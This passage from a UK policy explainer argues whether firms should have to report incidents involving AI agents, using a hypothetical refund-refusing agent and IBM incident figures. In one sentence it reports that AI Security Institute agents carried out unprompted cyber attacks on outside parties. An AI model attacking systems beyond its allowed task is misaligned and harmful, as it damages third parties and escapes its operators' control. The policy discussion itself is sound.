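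| Any controller of personal data | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Those people, without undue delay |
| Operators of essential services and some digital providers | An incident that seriously disrupts the service | Their regulator, within 72 hours of awareness |
| Financial firms | Matters the FCA would expect to know about | The FCA, immediately if serious |

These duties miss some large failures. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly refuses refunds on faulty goods to 5,000 customers. No personal data has leaked and the website still works, so the retailer doesn't have to report anything. Each customer sees only one refusal, and if ten retailers use the same faulty software, nobody may connect the cases. A duty to report such failures could reveal the pattern, and would start to provide the incident counts that commissioned surveys can't. UK airlines have had to report many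 kinds of safety incident for decades, even when nobody was hurt.

Voluntary disclosure can work too. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, the AI Security Institute declared an incident after its agents attacked outsiders, and authorities including the NCSC were briefed the same day. But a retailer has much less reason to publicise its failures than the institute, a public body whose job is to study such behaviour.

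The volume of reports is a serious objection to requiring firms to report agent incidents. IBM's respondents averaged 54 agent incidents a year that a person had to correct. If 2,000 large UK companies each reported that many, a regulator would receive 108,000 reports a year, or more than 400 every working day. Most would be about minor failures, such as a toaster arriving late. Firms would also have to decide what counts as an agent, and might report the same incident to the ICO, the FCA and a new AI regulator.

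A duty to report could also discourage firms from looking for problems. If the duty began when a firm became aware of a problem, as it does in data protection law, a firm that checked every refund would have much more to report than one that checked none. It is also fair to ask why a firm should have to report refunds wrongly refused by an agent when it wouldn't have to report the same refusals by a clerk.

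The case for a narrower duty is stronger. The government could require firms to report any automated system that wrongly costs, say, 500 customers money, which would avoid the need to define an agent. It could keep the reports confidential so that firms had less to lose by making them. The EU's AI Act also takes a narrow approach. It requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but an ordinary refund agent would not count as high-risk.
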